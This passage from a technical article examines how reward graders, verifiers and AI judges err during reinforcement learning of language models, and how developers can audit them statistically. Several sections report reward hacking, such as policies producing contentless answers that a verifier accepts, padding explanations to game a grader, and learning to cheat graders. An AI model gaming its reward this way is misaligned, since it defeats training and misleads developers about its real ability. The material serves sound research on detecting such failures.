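Suppose the Llama policy gains 6 points with the Llama judge and 9 with the Qwen judge, while the Qwen policy gains 3 and 10. K is then 2. A team that trained only the Llama policy would conclude that kinship reduces the gain by 3 points, and a team that trained only the Qwen policy would conclude that it increases the gain by 7. Both would be wrong because the Qwen judge is better overall, a difference that cancels out in K. Malik and colleagues trained only one policy, so their result has this weakness.

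The closest existing experiment is in *DRT* (2026), a paper on reasoning about images and text. *DRT* repeated a full 200-step training run with judges from different families, and the policy's final accuracy hardly changed. At three stages of training, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also rescored 16,000 outputs that a Qwen judge had scored, and their scores had correlations of about 0.94 with the Qwen judge's rewards. When judges agree that closely, the choice between them can't make much difference. The experiment also used a single policy, so it can't separate the effect of a judge's kinship with the policy from that of the judge's general quality.

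A check that takes fewer resources is to rescore a trained policy's outputs with an unrelated judge. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) describes doing this with DeepSeek-V3.2 for a Qwen policy that was trained to act as a caregiver using a Qwen judge. Large disagreement between the judges would be a warning, but agreement would be weaker evidence because Zhou's unrelated judges also accepted many of the policy's errors. Agreement also would not show which judge would have produced the better policy if used for training.

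A decisive experiment would therefore need tasks on which the judges disagree, several runs for each pairing, and an answer key or careful human ratings as the ground truth. It should include both reward models and judges that write verdicts, with the same training data for both families. Recording each grader's false acceptance rate and ranking accuracy on each policy's outputs during the runs would show whether a grader related to the policy can accept more errors and still train it better.

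## Verifiers of mathematics, code and other checkable work

When a problem has a definite answer, a verifier can compare the policy's answer with an answer key. The right answer is the same whichever model writes it, and some verifiers are almost equally good for every policy. Others reject more right answers or accept more wrong ones when a different model writes them. Even a verifier with constant error rates can be much more useful for training one policy than another.

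### Two rates and the gap between them

The *true acceptance rate* is the share of right answers that a verifier accepts. The *true rejection rate* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, or 1 minus the false-acceptance rate. Their sum minus 1 is the acceptance gap used for AI judges, expressed as a fraction instead of in percentage points.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, explains that if a verifier's errors are random, the gap scales the learning signal. The policy learns slowly when the gap is small, learns nothing when it is zero, and is pushed towards wrong answers when it is negative. The verifier in the example of models W and S has a gap of 0.9 on W and 0.2 on S.

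Many studies instead report *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right. Precision depends on the policy even when the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at constant rates. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. If a policy is right 70% of the time, the verifier's precision is 99.5%. If the policy is right only 5% of the time, precision falls to 83%, because there are many more wrong answers to accept.

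### How different verifiers err

Rule-based checkers extract the final answer and compare it with the key. They rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" when the key has "3 hours". How often this happens depends heavily on the settings. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common maths checkers checked the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

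Unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs, but tests written by a language model can instead be too strict. In one audit, 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to repair a test suite were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Verifiers that are language models usually err by accepting wrong answers. The table shows error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected from two studies. The first two rows cover MATH-500, and the third covers a different set of answers in which mistakes were introduced artificially.

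| Verifier | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

Even a rule-based checker's error rate can depend on the policy. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on answers to problems from four maths datasets. Precision was above 99%, but on the hardest dataset only 78% of one strong model's right answers were accepted. The checkers also rejected more right answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to problems that only strong models can solve, whose answers tend to be complicated and hard to match. The checker treats a given answer the same way whichever model wrote it, but a stronger policy produces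 more right answers that are hard to match.

The damage from a wrong answer key also depends on the policy, and can be smaller than expected. Some methods have no key and use the policy's own most common answer instead. In one experiment in the survey, only 37% of these majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct because the policy's wrong answers were so varied that few matched the wrong majority. A policy that always made the same mistake would be rewarded for it each time. In a longer run with majority-answer rewards, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

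### Fifteen models as authors and verifiers

Without an answer key, a verifier has to judge the solution itself. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested how well language models do this by having 15 models both write and check answers. The models had between 2 and 72 billion parameters, apart from GPT-4o, whose size is not public. The 12 benchmarks contained 2,347 maths, 1,196 knowledge and 901 reasoning problems. Each model answered every problem 64 times, and the team defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. Each verifier then judged up to eight answers per problem from each model, half of them correct where possible.

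Verifiers accepted a steadily larger share of right answers as problems became easier, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so on a hard problem they could reject a right answer because their own was wrong. When verifiers rejected right answers to hard problems, 39.1% of their written verdicts contained such a mistake.

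The strength of the model that wrote the answers mainly affected how often verifiers rejected wrong ones. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Even if it had accepted every right answer from Qwen3-32B, its acceptance gap between right and wrong answers would have been only 0.17. These rejection rates cover only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the drop isn't simply due to the stronger model getting different problems wrong.

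Part of this contrast may arise because the verifier and the stronger model are both Qwen models. But the decline appeared in all three subject areas and with nearly all verifiers, so that can't be the only reason.

Zhou and colleagues also used a separate language model to look for surface-level errors, such as contradictions within a solution. Stronger models made fewer of these errors, and their wrong solutions more often contained an early mistake, such as a missed case, followed by consistent reasoning. The polished errors in the invented example follow this pattern, although the analysis doesn't prove that consistency misled the verifiers.

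The same verifier can therefore help a weak model more than a strong one. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points higher than Gemma2-9B's. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap among accepted answers was only 2.5 points. This was a favourable case, since over whole subject areas filtering narrowed most gaps between weaker and stronger models by 30% to 50%.

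A stronger verifier did not solve the problem. When strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B each raised accuracy by at most 10 points.

This experiment compared different models and did not train any. If a policy's errors become more polished as it improves, a verifier without an answer key should catch fewer of them, but the experiment did not test this. An answer key removes much of the difficulty, because a well-argued solution with the wrong final answer still fails to match the key.

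### When a more accurate verifier trains a worse policy

Huang and colleagues tested whether a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set predicts training results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with GRPO, using either a rule-based checker alone or a hybrid in which a small language model rechecked every answer the rules rejected. The small model was either an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model or a version of it that they had fine-tuned to verify answers. In the table, precision and the true acceptance rate are for the small model's checks only, and the last column is the policy's best average score over six maths tests. The policy's average before training was 41.0.

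| Verifier | Precision | True acceptance rate | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | – | – | 55.0 |
| Rules and off-the-shelf model | 68% | 49% | 57.3 |
| Rules and fine-tuned model | 73% | 62% | 55.6 |

The fine-tuned verifier was better on both measures but trained a worse policy. To find out why, the team had GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. After about 450 steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell. The policy had learned to write answers that the verifier accepted even though they had no real content. The figure of 55.6 comes from the best checkpoint, so it understates the later collapse.

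The fixed test set consisted of genuine attempts by other models, so it contained nothing like the answers the policy found. A different verifier, which gives a verdict without written reasoning, did not have this problem. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

The choice of verifier also matters more for some problems than for others. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* compared a rule-based checker with 13 language models on 168 answers, then trained policies with both kinds of verifier. Using a strong language model as the verifier helped most where answers were hard to check, and less on a dataset where many answers were plain numbers.

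A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set still roughly indicates how useful it will be for training. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, verifiers that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it was before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But in another, replacing a rule-based checker with a far more accurate model improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

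### Whether the policy finds the flaw

The off-the-shelf verifier in Huang and colleagues' experiment was not robust either. It accepted more than 20% of deliberately empty or misleading answers in four of the six categories the team highlights. Yet the policy trained with it never exploited this weakness. The team suggests that the policy was not strong enough to find it. If so, a more capable policy trained with the same verifier might exploit it.

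Exploitation depends on more than strength, since a policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes triggers it by chance. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted flaws in an arithmetic checker so that it accepted any answer with a particular feature. The damage depended on how often the policy already wrote such answers and how much extra reward they earned, the same product of probability and advantage that determines an output's pull. The policy's accuracy was 0.6% after training with one flaw, compared with 85.6% after clean training. The policy did not exploit another flaw that worked only half the time.

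In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated the grader, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. Two Qwen models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

Some verifier flaws do no visible harm. Incomplete unit tests inflated one policy's training reward by 8.37 points, but its accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the inflation did not grow over 800 steps. A developer who knew only how often the tests accepted wrong programs could not have predicted whether the flaw would do harm.

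Policies also differ in how well they tolerate random errors, which they can't exploit. When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. The acceptance gap was 0.2 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama, so Llama did worse despite having the better signal.

### Training with random rewards

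Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained policies with rewards of 1 or 0 assigned at random, regardless of correctness, which gives an acceptance gap of zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 from correct rewards. Rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong one raised its score by 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo models trained with these rewards mostly stayed flat or got worse.

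Not every Qwen model gains much from random rewards. The Qwen3-1.7B policy trained with the calibrated maths grader gained only 0.6 points from them in a comparison run.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of Python code in its reasoning, which it did in 65% of its answers before training, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 90%. Simply making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

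Shao and colleagues point to *clipping* to explain how random rewards could favour any habit when the average advantage of every answer is zero. Clipping is a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, an update can raise a probability of 50% to 60%, but a probability of 1% only to 1.2%. They argue that this favours whatever the policy already tends to write. In their experiments, runs without clipping did not reliably produce the gain.

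Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and they calculated that its effect was at least 17 times smaller than that of the ordinary update. QwQ-32B and a Llama model fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning also improved, so the gains are not limited to Qwen2.5-Math.

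Chen and colleagues argue that the effect of random rewards depends on how strong the policy is relative to the problems. If n of G answers are right, a perfect verifier gives the right ones a total advantage of n(G − n)/G, while random rewards give them zero on average. The lost advantage is 4 when 8 of 16 answers are right, but only 1.75 when 14 are. This may explain why random rewards disturb a strong policy less, but not why the policy improves, since an average advantage of zero doesn't favour right answers. Their experiments still fit the argument. On harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B drifted without improving, while two stronger models made steady early gains.

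Another possible explanation, from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is that training helped Qwen recall answers, since it had apparently seen many of the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could complete any problems from a benchmark released later. When the team trained and tested Qwen on newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

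*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this account by identifying layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall during such training. Chen and colleagues object that a smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also be contaminated, did not improve. But they note signs of contamination in the models behind their distilled Llama, so its gains can't rule out memorisation.

Contamination probably accounts for much of the gain on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues' own results support this, since rewards other than correct ones changed scores by only −0.4 to 4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. In their revised 2026 abstract, they accept that large gains from random rewards need not reflect real improvement in ability.

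The cause, whatever it is, lies in the policy, because the rewards were equally uninformative for every model. A rise in a policy's test score is therefore weak evidence that its verifier is good. A developer who tested an uninformative verifier only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B could have concluded that it was nearly as useful as an answer key.

### Scoring steps by another policy's progress

Most verifiers judge only a finished answer. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, which can show a policy where it went wrong. It might seem natural to score a step by whether it is mathematically correct, but a correct step can be useless, and a clumsy one can lead to the solution. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, instead score a step by how much it raises another policy's chance of reaching the right answer:

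$$A^{\mu}(s,a)=Q^{\mu}(s,a)-V^{\mu}(s)$$

Here s is the solution so far, a is the new step, and μ is the other policy, called the *prover* (unrelated to prover-verifier games). V is the prover's chance of success if it takes over before the step, and Q is its chance if it takes over afterwards. A step that raises this chance from 30% to 50% scores 0.2. Training adds a multiple of this score to the usual reward for a correct final answer.

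The policy in training can't usefully be its own prover. Policy-gradient training already compares outcomes with the policy's own average, so the extra score would add no information. A very weak prover fails and a very strong one succeeds whatever the step, so both give nearly every step a score of zero. Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding steps by a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in that chance. The policy learned only to rephrase the question, because the prover could still solve the problem from there.

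One way to make a suitable prover is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any is right. If the policy succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table uses this formula to score a good step, in percentage points, for two invented policies. The step raises the weaker policy's chance of success from 5% to 10% and the stronger one's from 40% to 50%.

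| Prover | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 15.8 | 6.7 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 15.9 | under 0.01 |

With 32 attempts, the prover triples the signal for the weaker policy and eliminates it for the stronger one. Setlur and colleagues prove more generally that, in an idealised form of training, the guaranteed improvement grows with the variance of the prover's scores over the steps the policy writes, and shrinks if the prover and the policy disagree strongly about which steps are good. Both the variance and the disagreement depend on the policy, as reward variance does.

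The team tested this with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. When they used step scores to guide a search for solutions, the best prover was the 9B model for the 2B policy and the 27B model for the 9B policy. For the 27B policy, the weaker 9B model worked best.

Results varied less in reinforcement learning. Of the 2B and 9B models the team tried as provers, the 2B model was better for both the 2B and the 9B policy. Step scores raised accuracy by more than 7 points over rewards for final answers alone. Both policies soon became stronger than their provers, yet the verifiers trained on those provers remained useful without updates. A prover must suit the policy in training, but these results suggest that one prover can suit several policies and remain suitable as they improve.

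Step-level verifiers can also reward style. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 43% of a policy's gain in reward from such a verifier disappeared when researchers rephrased the policy's solutions.

### Formal proofs

A verifier's accuracy depends least on the policy when the task is to prove a correctly stated theorem in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, however strange or convincing the proof looks. It almost never accepts an invalid proof or rejects a valid one, whichever policy wrote it.

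The kernel can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. The faults included statements that are trivially true or impossible to prove. A trivially true statement lets a policy earn a reward without solving the intended problem, and policies may differ in how readily they find such shortcuts.

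The check is also less reliably accurate when a model has to translate ordinary answers into formal statements. In one such system, 84.5% of the accepted answers were right. That was accurate enough for training in at least one case, where the policy averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with an answer key.

Even a perfect proof checker isn't equally useful to every policy, because a policy that never completes a proof gets no signal from it.

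## How to test a grader on one particular model

With most graders, developers have to measure the error rates on outputs from the model they plan to train. Lean's kernel is an exception because it checks proofs almost equally well whichever policy wrote them. Developers can measure the error rates with an *audit*, which compares the grader's scores with more reliable labels and then tests what happens when the policy starts to favour high-scoring outputs. They can use simple probability calculations to work out how many labels an audit needs and how long its results stay valid once training begins.

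### The steps of an audit

| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draw random prompts from the training set | Trouble with the subjects and difficulty levels in training | Trouble with prompts that developers add later |
| 2. Sample several outputs per prompt from the policy | Errors that this policy makes often | Errors too rare to appear in the sample |
| 3. Get reference labels from an answer key, experts with ample time or a stronger grader | Wrong outputs that the grader accepts | Errors that the reference source also misses |
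| 4. Measure accuracy, false-acceptance rate, calibration and reward variance | A weak or misleading signal at the start | Changes that training brings |
| 5. Select outputs by best-of-n and label them | Rare outputs that the grader overrates | Slow learning, and outputs that the starting policy almost never writes |
| 6. Do a short training run and label its outputs | Slow learning, and flaws that the policy finds quickly | Flaws that it finds later |
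| 7. Repeat at later checkpoints | New kinds of error | Whatever happens between checkpoints |

The prompts matter because error rates depend on the task as well as the policy. The calibrated maths grader, for example, became overconfident when the problems got harder. Sampling settings matter too, since a higher temperature makes unusual outputs more likely.

A convenient design is to sample eight outputs for each prompt, score them all, and label one at random. Developers can compute the reward variance from the scores alone, and labelling only one output per prompt keeps the labelled outputs independent. Measuring ranking accuracy requires a right and a wrong output for the same prompt, so developers have to label more outputs for some prompts.

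### What an audit before training can predict

You can find some of a grader's weaknesses without any outputs from the policy. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why a security program had allowed or blocked an action. Software could determine exactly which features of the action decided the outcome, so the team knew the ground truth reward for every explanation. Before training policies on flawed versions of that reward, they tested each flawed grader on explanations they had constructed, and calculated how often it scored the worse of two explanations higher.

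One grader checked that the cited features were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. It preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time. In 150 steps, the policy learned to cite almost everything, and its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the grader's score reached 0.940. Another grader checked only the final decision and ranked explanations no better than chance. It soon gave every output full marks, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. An AI judge at first overrated the policy's explanations (0.884 against a true 0.731), but it seldom misranked them. The policy trained with it scored 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward.

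The audit of the grader and a short pilot run predicted the kind of failure but not its size. Training with the grader that ignored irrelevant features lowered the true score by 0.218 points in the original experiment, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten repeat runs with different software and models. In one comparison with the same grader, starting from a better-trained policy increased the loss from 0.017 to 0.087, so the damage from the grader's weakness depended on the policy being trained.

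Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, audited a grader using outputs from the model it would train. Before training, a small coding model wrote 16 programs for each of a set of short Python problems. Each problem had about three original tests, which would determine the reward, and roughly 105 extra tests, which served as the reference. Among the programs that passed a problem's original tests, Zhang calculated the share that failed the extra ones. This share predicted the problems on which faulty programs would later earn rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the training problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

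Zhang's audit also did not predict damage. In that experiment, described in the previous section, incomplete tests raised the reward but did no visible harm. The problem didn't grow during training, so the first audit remained informative throughout the run. Two other model families gave similar results, but all the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

### Finding labels better than the grader's

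If the reference source accepts the same wrong outputs as the grader, the audit will find no errors. If it wrongly rejects right outputs, the audit will report errors the grader didn't make. For example, if the reference rejects 2% of right outputs, a perfect grader would seem to accept wrong outputs almost 2% of the time, and a developer could not confirm that the real rate was below 1%.

Developers can correct false alarms by rechecking every disagreement between the grader and the reference. Zhang did this for 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests, and found that only 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Rechecking disagreements can't reveal errors that both the grader and the reference accept, so developers also have to recheck some outputs on which the two agree.

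Problems with known answers are often the easiest good reference to get. To audit a judge that will grade solutions without an answer key, developers can give it these problems, hide the answers from it, and check its verdicts against them. Access to the answer helps a judge grade. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports that a 32-billion-parameter judge given the reference answer was 10% better than a version without it. But problems with short, checkable answers may differ from the open-ended problems the judge will grade, and a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning.

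Where no answer key exists, a stronger AI judge can provide labels. *RLAnything* used the majority of eight votes by a stronger model as the correct label for each of its policy's steps. Repeated votes cancel out random mistakes, but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

A grader can agree with people on most outputs and still have a large bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a grader matching the ground truth on 85% of outputs can still overestimate or underestimate a policy's accuracy by 15 points. The bias can also differ from one policy to another.

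A reference judge that is weaker than the policies can rank them in reverse. Suppose several policies answer two-option questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge does. A better policy then disagrees with the judge more often, so the best policy gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues prove this for any such set of policies. In an audit of later checkpoints, if a policy had become more accurate than the reference judge, the grader would look worse for accepting the policy's right answers on questions the judge gets wrong.

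Experts with ample time are the remaining option, and probably the best one for long or open-ended work. The main studies of misleading outputs all imposed time limits, so it is unclear how many more errors these experts would catch. Expert labeling is also slow. If each label takes an hour, one person would need about seven and a half working weeks to produce 299 labels.

### Planted errors

Developers can also add a mistake to a correct output, so that they know the right label in advance. Software testers have long done this. *EvilCoder* (2020), which describes a tool for inserting security flaws into programs, argues that natural flaws are too sparse for meaningful statistics. By planting errors, developers can get as many wrong outputs as they need, even from a policy that is almost always right.

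Planted errors may not resemble real ones. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) raises this doubt about an earlier set of inserted bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) compares bugs that contractors inserted into code written by a model with natural bugs that people had found in such code. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to catch. But the natural bugs were not a fair sample either, because they included only those that someone had already noticed.

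A policy's own errors are likely to differ from planted ones. When a strong model makes an early mistake, the rest of its solution often follows consistently from it, while a planted mistake may contradict the text around it. Training also favours errors that the grader overrates, and a person planting errors doesn't get that feedback. Developers could make planted errors more like the policy's own by asking the policy to argue for a wrong answer, or by copying mistakes it has made before.

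Planted errors are therefore better for finding weaknesses than for estimating error rates. A grader that accepts many of them has a weakness, but one that rejects them all may still accept the policy's own mistakes.

### How many labels are enough

An *accepted error* is a wrong output that the grader accepts. In the example of models W and S, accepted errors make up 6% of W's outputs and 24% of S's. If a model's true rate of accepted errors is r, the chance of finding none among n independent outputs is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at 1% and n at 299, this chance is just under 5%, so a developer who finds none among 299 labelled outputs can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% requires finding none among 2,995.

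A good grader can easily fail this test. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of finding no accepted errors among 299 outputs is only 22%, and at 0.1% it is 74%. Developers can allow for some errors by labelling more outputs, since one accepted error in 473 outputs, or two in 628, also supports a limit of 1%. They have to choose the number of outputs beforehand, because sampling until the grader passes would invalidate the confidence level.

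In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), an AI judge accepted none of the bad resolutions among 292 cases with human labels, which puts the upper limit on accepted errors at 1.02%. But it accepted only 64.6% of the good resolutions. A grader that rejected everything would pass a test that measured only accepted errors, so an audit also needs a minimum acceptance rate for good outputs.

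The 292 resolutions came from existing software tools, but the judge was meant to grade resolutions written by language models. The limit applies to model-written resolutions only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both kinds. In a smaller sample, a differently configured judge accepted two of four bad resolutions.

All these calculations assume that outputs are independent. Zhang's 2,821 programs came from a limited number of problems, and programs for the same problem tended to fail for the same reason. When this is taken into account, the 95% interval for the share that was definitely wrong ran from 36% to 61%, about as wide as 66 independent programs would give. Likewise, 299 outputs from 20 prompts would provide much less information than one output from each of 299 prompts.

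### When the policy is rarely wrong

The false-acceptance rate is harder to measure because only wrong outputs count towards it. To show that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs 299 wrong outputs, all of which the grader rejects. Showing that it is below 10% takes 29 wrong outputs, again all rejected.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Labels needed for a 1% limit | Labels needed for a 10% limit |
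|---|---|---|
| 60% (model W) | about 500 | about 50 |
| 30% (model S) | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| 5% | about 6,000 | about 580 |
| 1% | about 30,000 | about 2,900 |

Limiting accepted errors instead takes far fewer labels, and only for accepted outputs. But a low rate of accepted errors can be nearly meaningless when the policy is strong. If a policy is wrong 0.5% of the time, a grader that accepts everything will keep accepted errors below 1%, yet the policy can't learn anything from it. Developers of strong policies can reduce the labelling by choosing harder prompts, on which the policy is wrong more often, but the result then applies only to those prompts.

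### Saving labels with a second judge

Several recent methods combine a few reliable labels with many cheap ones from an AI judge. In *prediction-powered inference*, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j-\hat y_j)$$

where ŷ is the judge's label and y the reliable one. The judge labels N outputs alone, and m further outputs have both labels. A label can be 1 for an accepted error and 0 for anything else. Suppose a second judge finds accepted errors in 4% of 10,000 outputs. On a separate random sample, experts find 6% and the judge finds 5%. The estimate is then 4% plus the 1-point difference, or 5%.

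How much a judge reduces the number of reliable labels needed depends on the judge. The table shows how many reliable labels it takes to estimate a policy's accuracy to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, if the true accuracy is 70% and the judge's labels are unlimited. It uses variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Judge accepts 90% of right outputs and rejects 70% of wrong ones | Judge accepts 95% of right outputs and rejects 95% of wrong ones |
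|---|---|---|
| Reliable labels alone | 323 | 323 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 246 | 77 |
| Same, with the judge's weight tuned | 202 | 71 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 538 | 91 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction, originally for medical tests, estimates how often the judge accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones, then uses those rates to estimate the policy's accuracy. With the weaker judge, it needs more labels than using no judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in practice in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and the correction never gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. It did give a more precise estimate on AlpacaEval, which is an easier test for the judge.

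The better judge in the table saves about $250 if a human label costs $1, and about $12,600 if an expert label costs $50. Ten thousand AI labels cost less than $100 by Lambert's estimate, so the reliable labels usually account for most of the cost.

It is hardest to reduce the number of reliable labels needed for the strongest policies. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the policy at the task, no method of this kind can cut that number by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

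The reliable labels must also come from the policy under audit. Lee and colleagues note that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the new outputs are right more or less often than the labelled ones, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. In the example of models W and S, the verifier's error rates differ between the two models. On W, it accepts every right answer and rejects 90% of wrong ones. It accepts 94% of S's answers, so a correction using W's error rates puts S's accuracy at 93%, but S is right only 70% of the time. Prediction-powered inference with W's labels would give 88%.

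*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adapts the idea to test whether the failure rate is below a limit. Suppose a judge flags 90% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones. If 10% of outputs were bad, it would flag 13.5% of all outputs (0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90%). To show that fewer than 10% are bad, a developer has to show that the judge would flag fewer than 13.5%, allowing for uncertainty in the 90% and 5% rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together from both sets of labels.

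These methods help less with very rare errors. Even if experts and the second judge agree on all 299 outputs they check, they might disagree on almost 1% of the rest, and some of those could be errors that the grader accepted.

### Best-of-n and a short training run

A random sample may contain few of the outputs that training will favour. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs to each prompt, makes them more common. Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs are wrong but get the grader's highest scores. A random sample of 299 outputs would contain about three of them. If the developer used best-of-16 on 299 prompts, the 299 selected outputs would include about 44.

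Low reward variance has no effect on best-of-n, so a short training run is a useful further test. The run should use the planned training method, because Shang and colleagues found that a grader's effect depends on the learning algorithm as well as the starting policy. Developers can track how many groups contain only identical scores, but they also need reliable labels for outputs from the end of the run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found in simulations that the same training record was compatible with different trends in correctness, so the scores alone could not reveal over-optimisation.

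A pilot can also end too early. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the policy began to exploit the fine-tuned verifier only after about 450 steps, so a 100-step pilot would not have shown the problem.

Checks can continue during the main run. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proposes using a fixed number of strong checks, starting with groups that have few accepted outputs. In a group of eight, a single accepted output has an advantage of 0.875, while each of seven accepted outputs has an advantage of 0.125. A mistaken acceptance therefore gets seven times as much weight in the first case. These checks can catch the most influential errors, but they don't cover a random sample of outputs, so developers can't simply average the results to estimate the error rate.

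### How long a result lasts

Let E be the set of accepted errors for a prompt. If the new policy gives no output more than C times its old probability, then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(E)=\sum_{y\in E}\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y)\;\le\;C\sum_{y\in E}\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)=C\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(E)$$

so the rate of accepted errors grows at most C-fold. For best-of-n, C is n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that when no two outputs have the same score, the chance of selecting output y is

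$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n$$

where F(y) is the probability that a random output scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores lower. Their difference is y's original probability. Since aⁿ − bⁿ equals (a − b) times a sum of n terms, none of them above 1, selection makes y at most n times as likely.

Best-of-16 can therefore raise a rate of 1% to at most 16%. A slightly tighter limit is 14.9%, the chance that at least one of the 16 outputs is an accepted error (1 − 0.99¹⁶). For model W, whose rate is 6%, this tighter limit is 63%. How close the rate comes to the limit depends on the grader. A reward model that scored polished errors above right answers would reach the limit. The verifier in the example scores the two equally, so the rate rises only to about 13%.

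The false-acceptance rate has no such limit. Best-of-16 with that verifier removes almost every obvious error, so nearly all of W's remaining errors are polished ones that the verifier accepts. The verifier's false-acceptance rate rises from 10% to almost 100%, even though W's answers have become much more accurate. A limit on accepted errors is therefore easier to carry over to a changed policy.

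After training, C can be enormous. If each token of a 200-token output becomes 5% more likely, the whole output becomes about 17,000 times as likely. Developers also can't check every possible output, but they can choose a smaller C, sample from the new policy, and measure what share of its outputs have become more than C times as likely. The new rate is at most that share plus C times the old rate. If 2% of the new policy's outputs have become more than five times as likely, a rate of 1% can rise to at most 7%.

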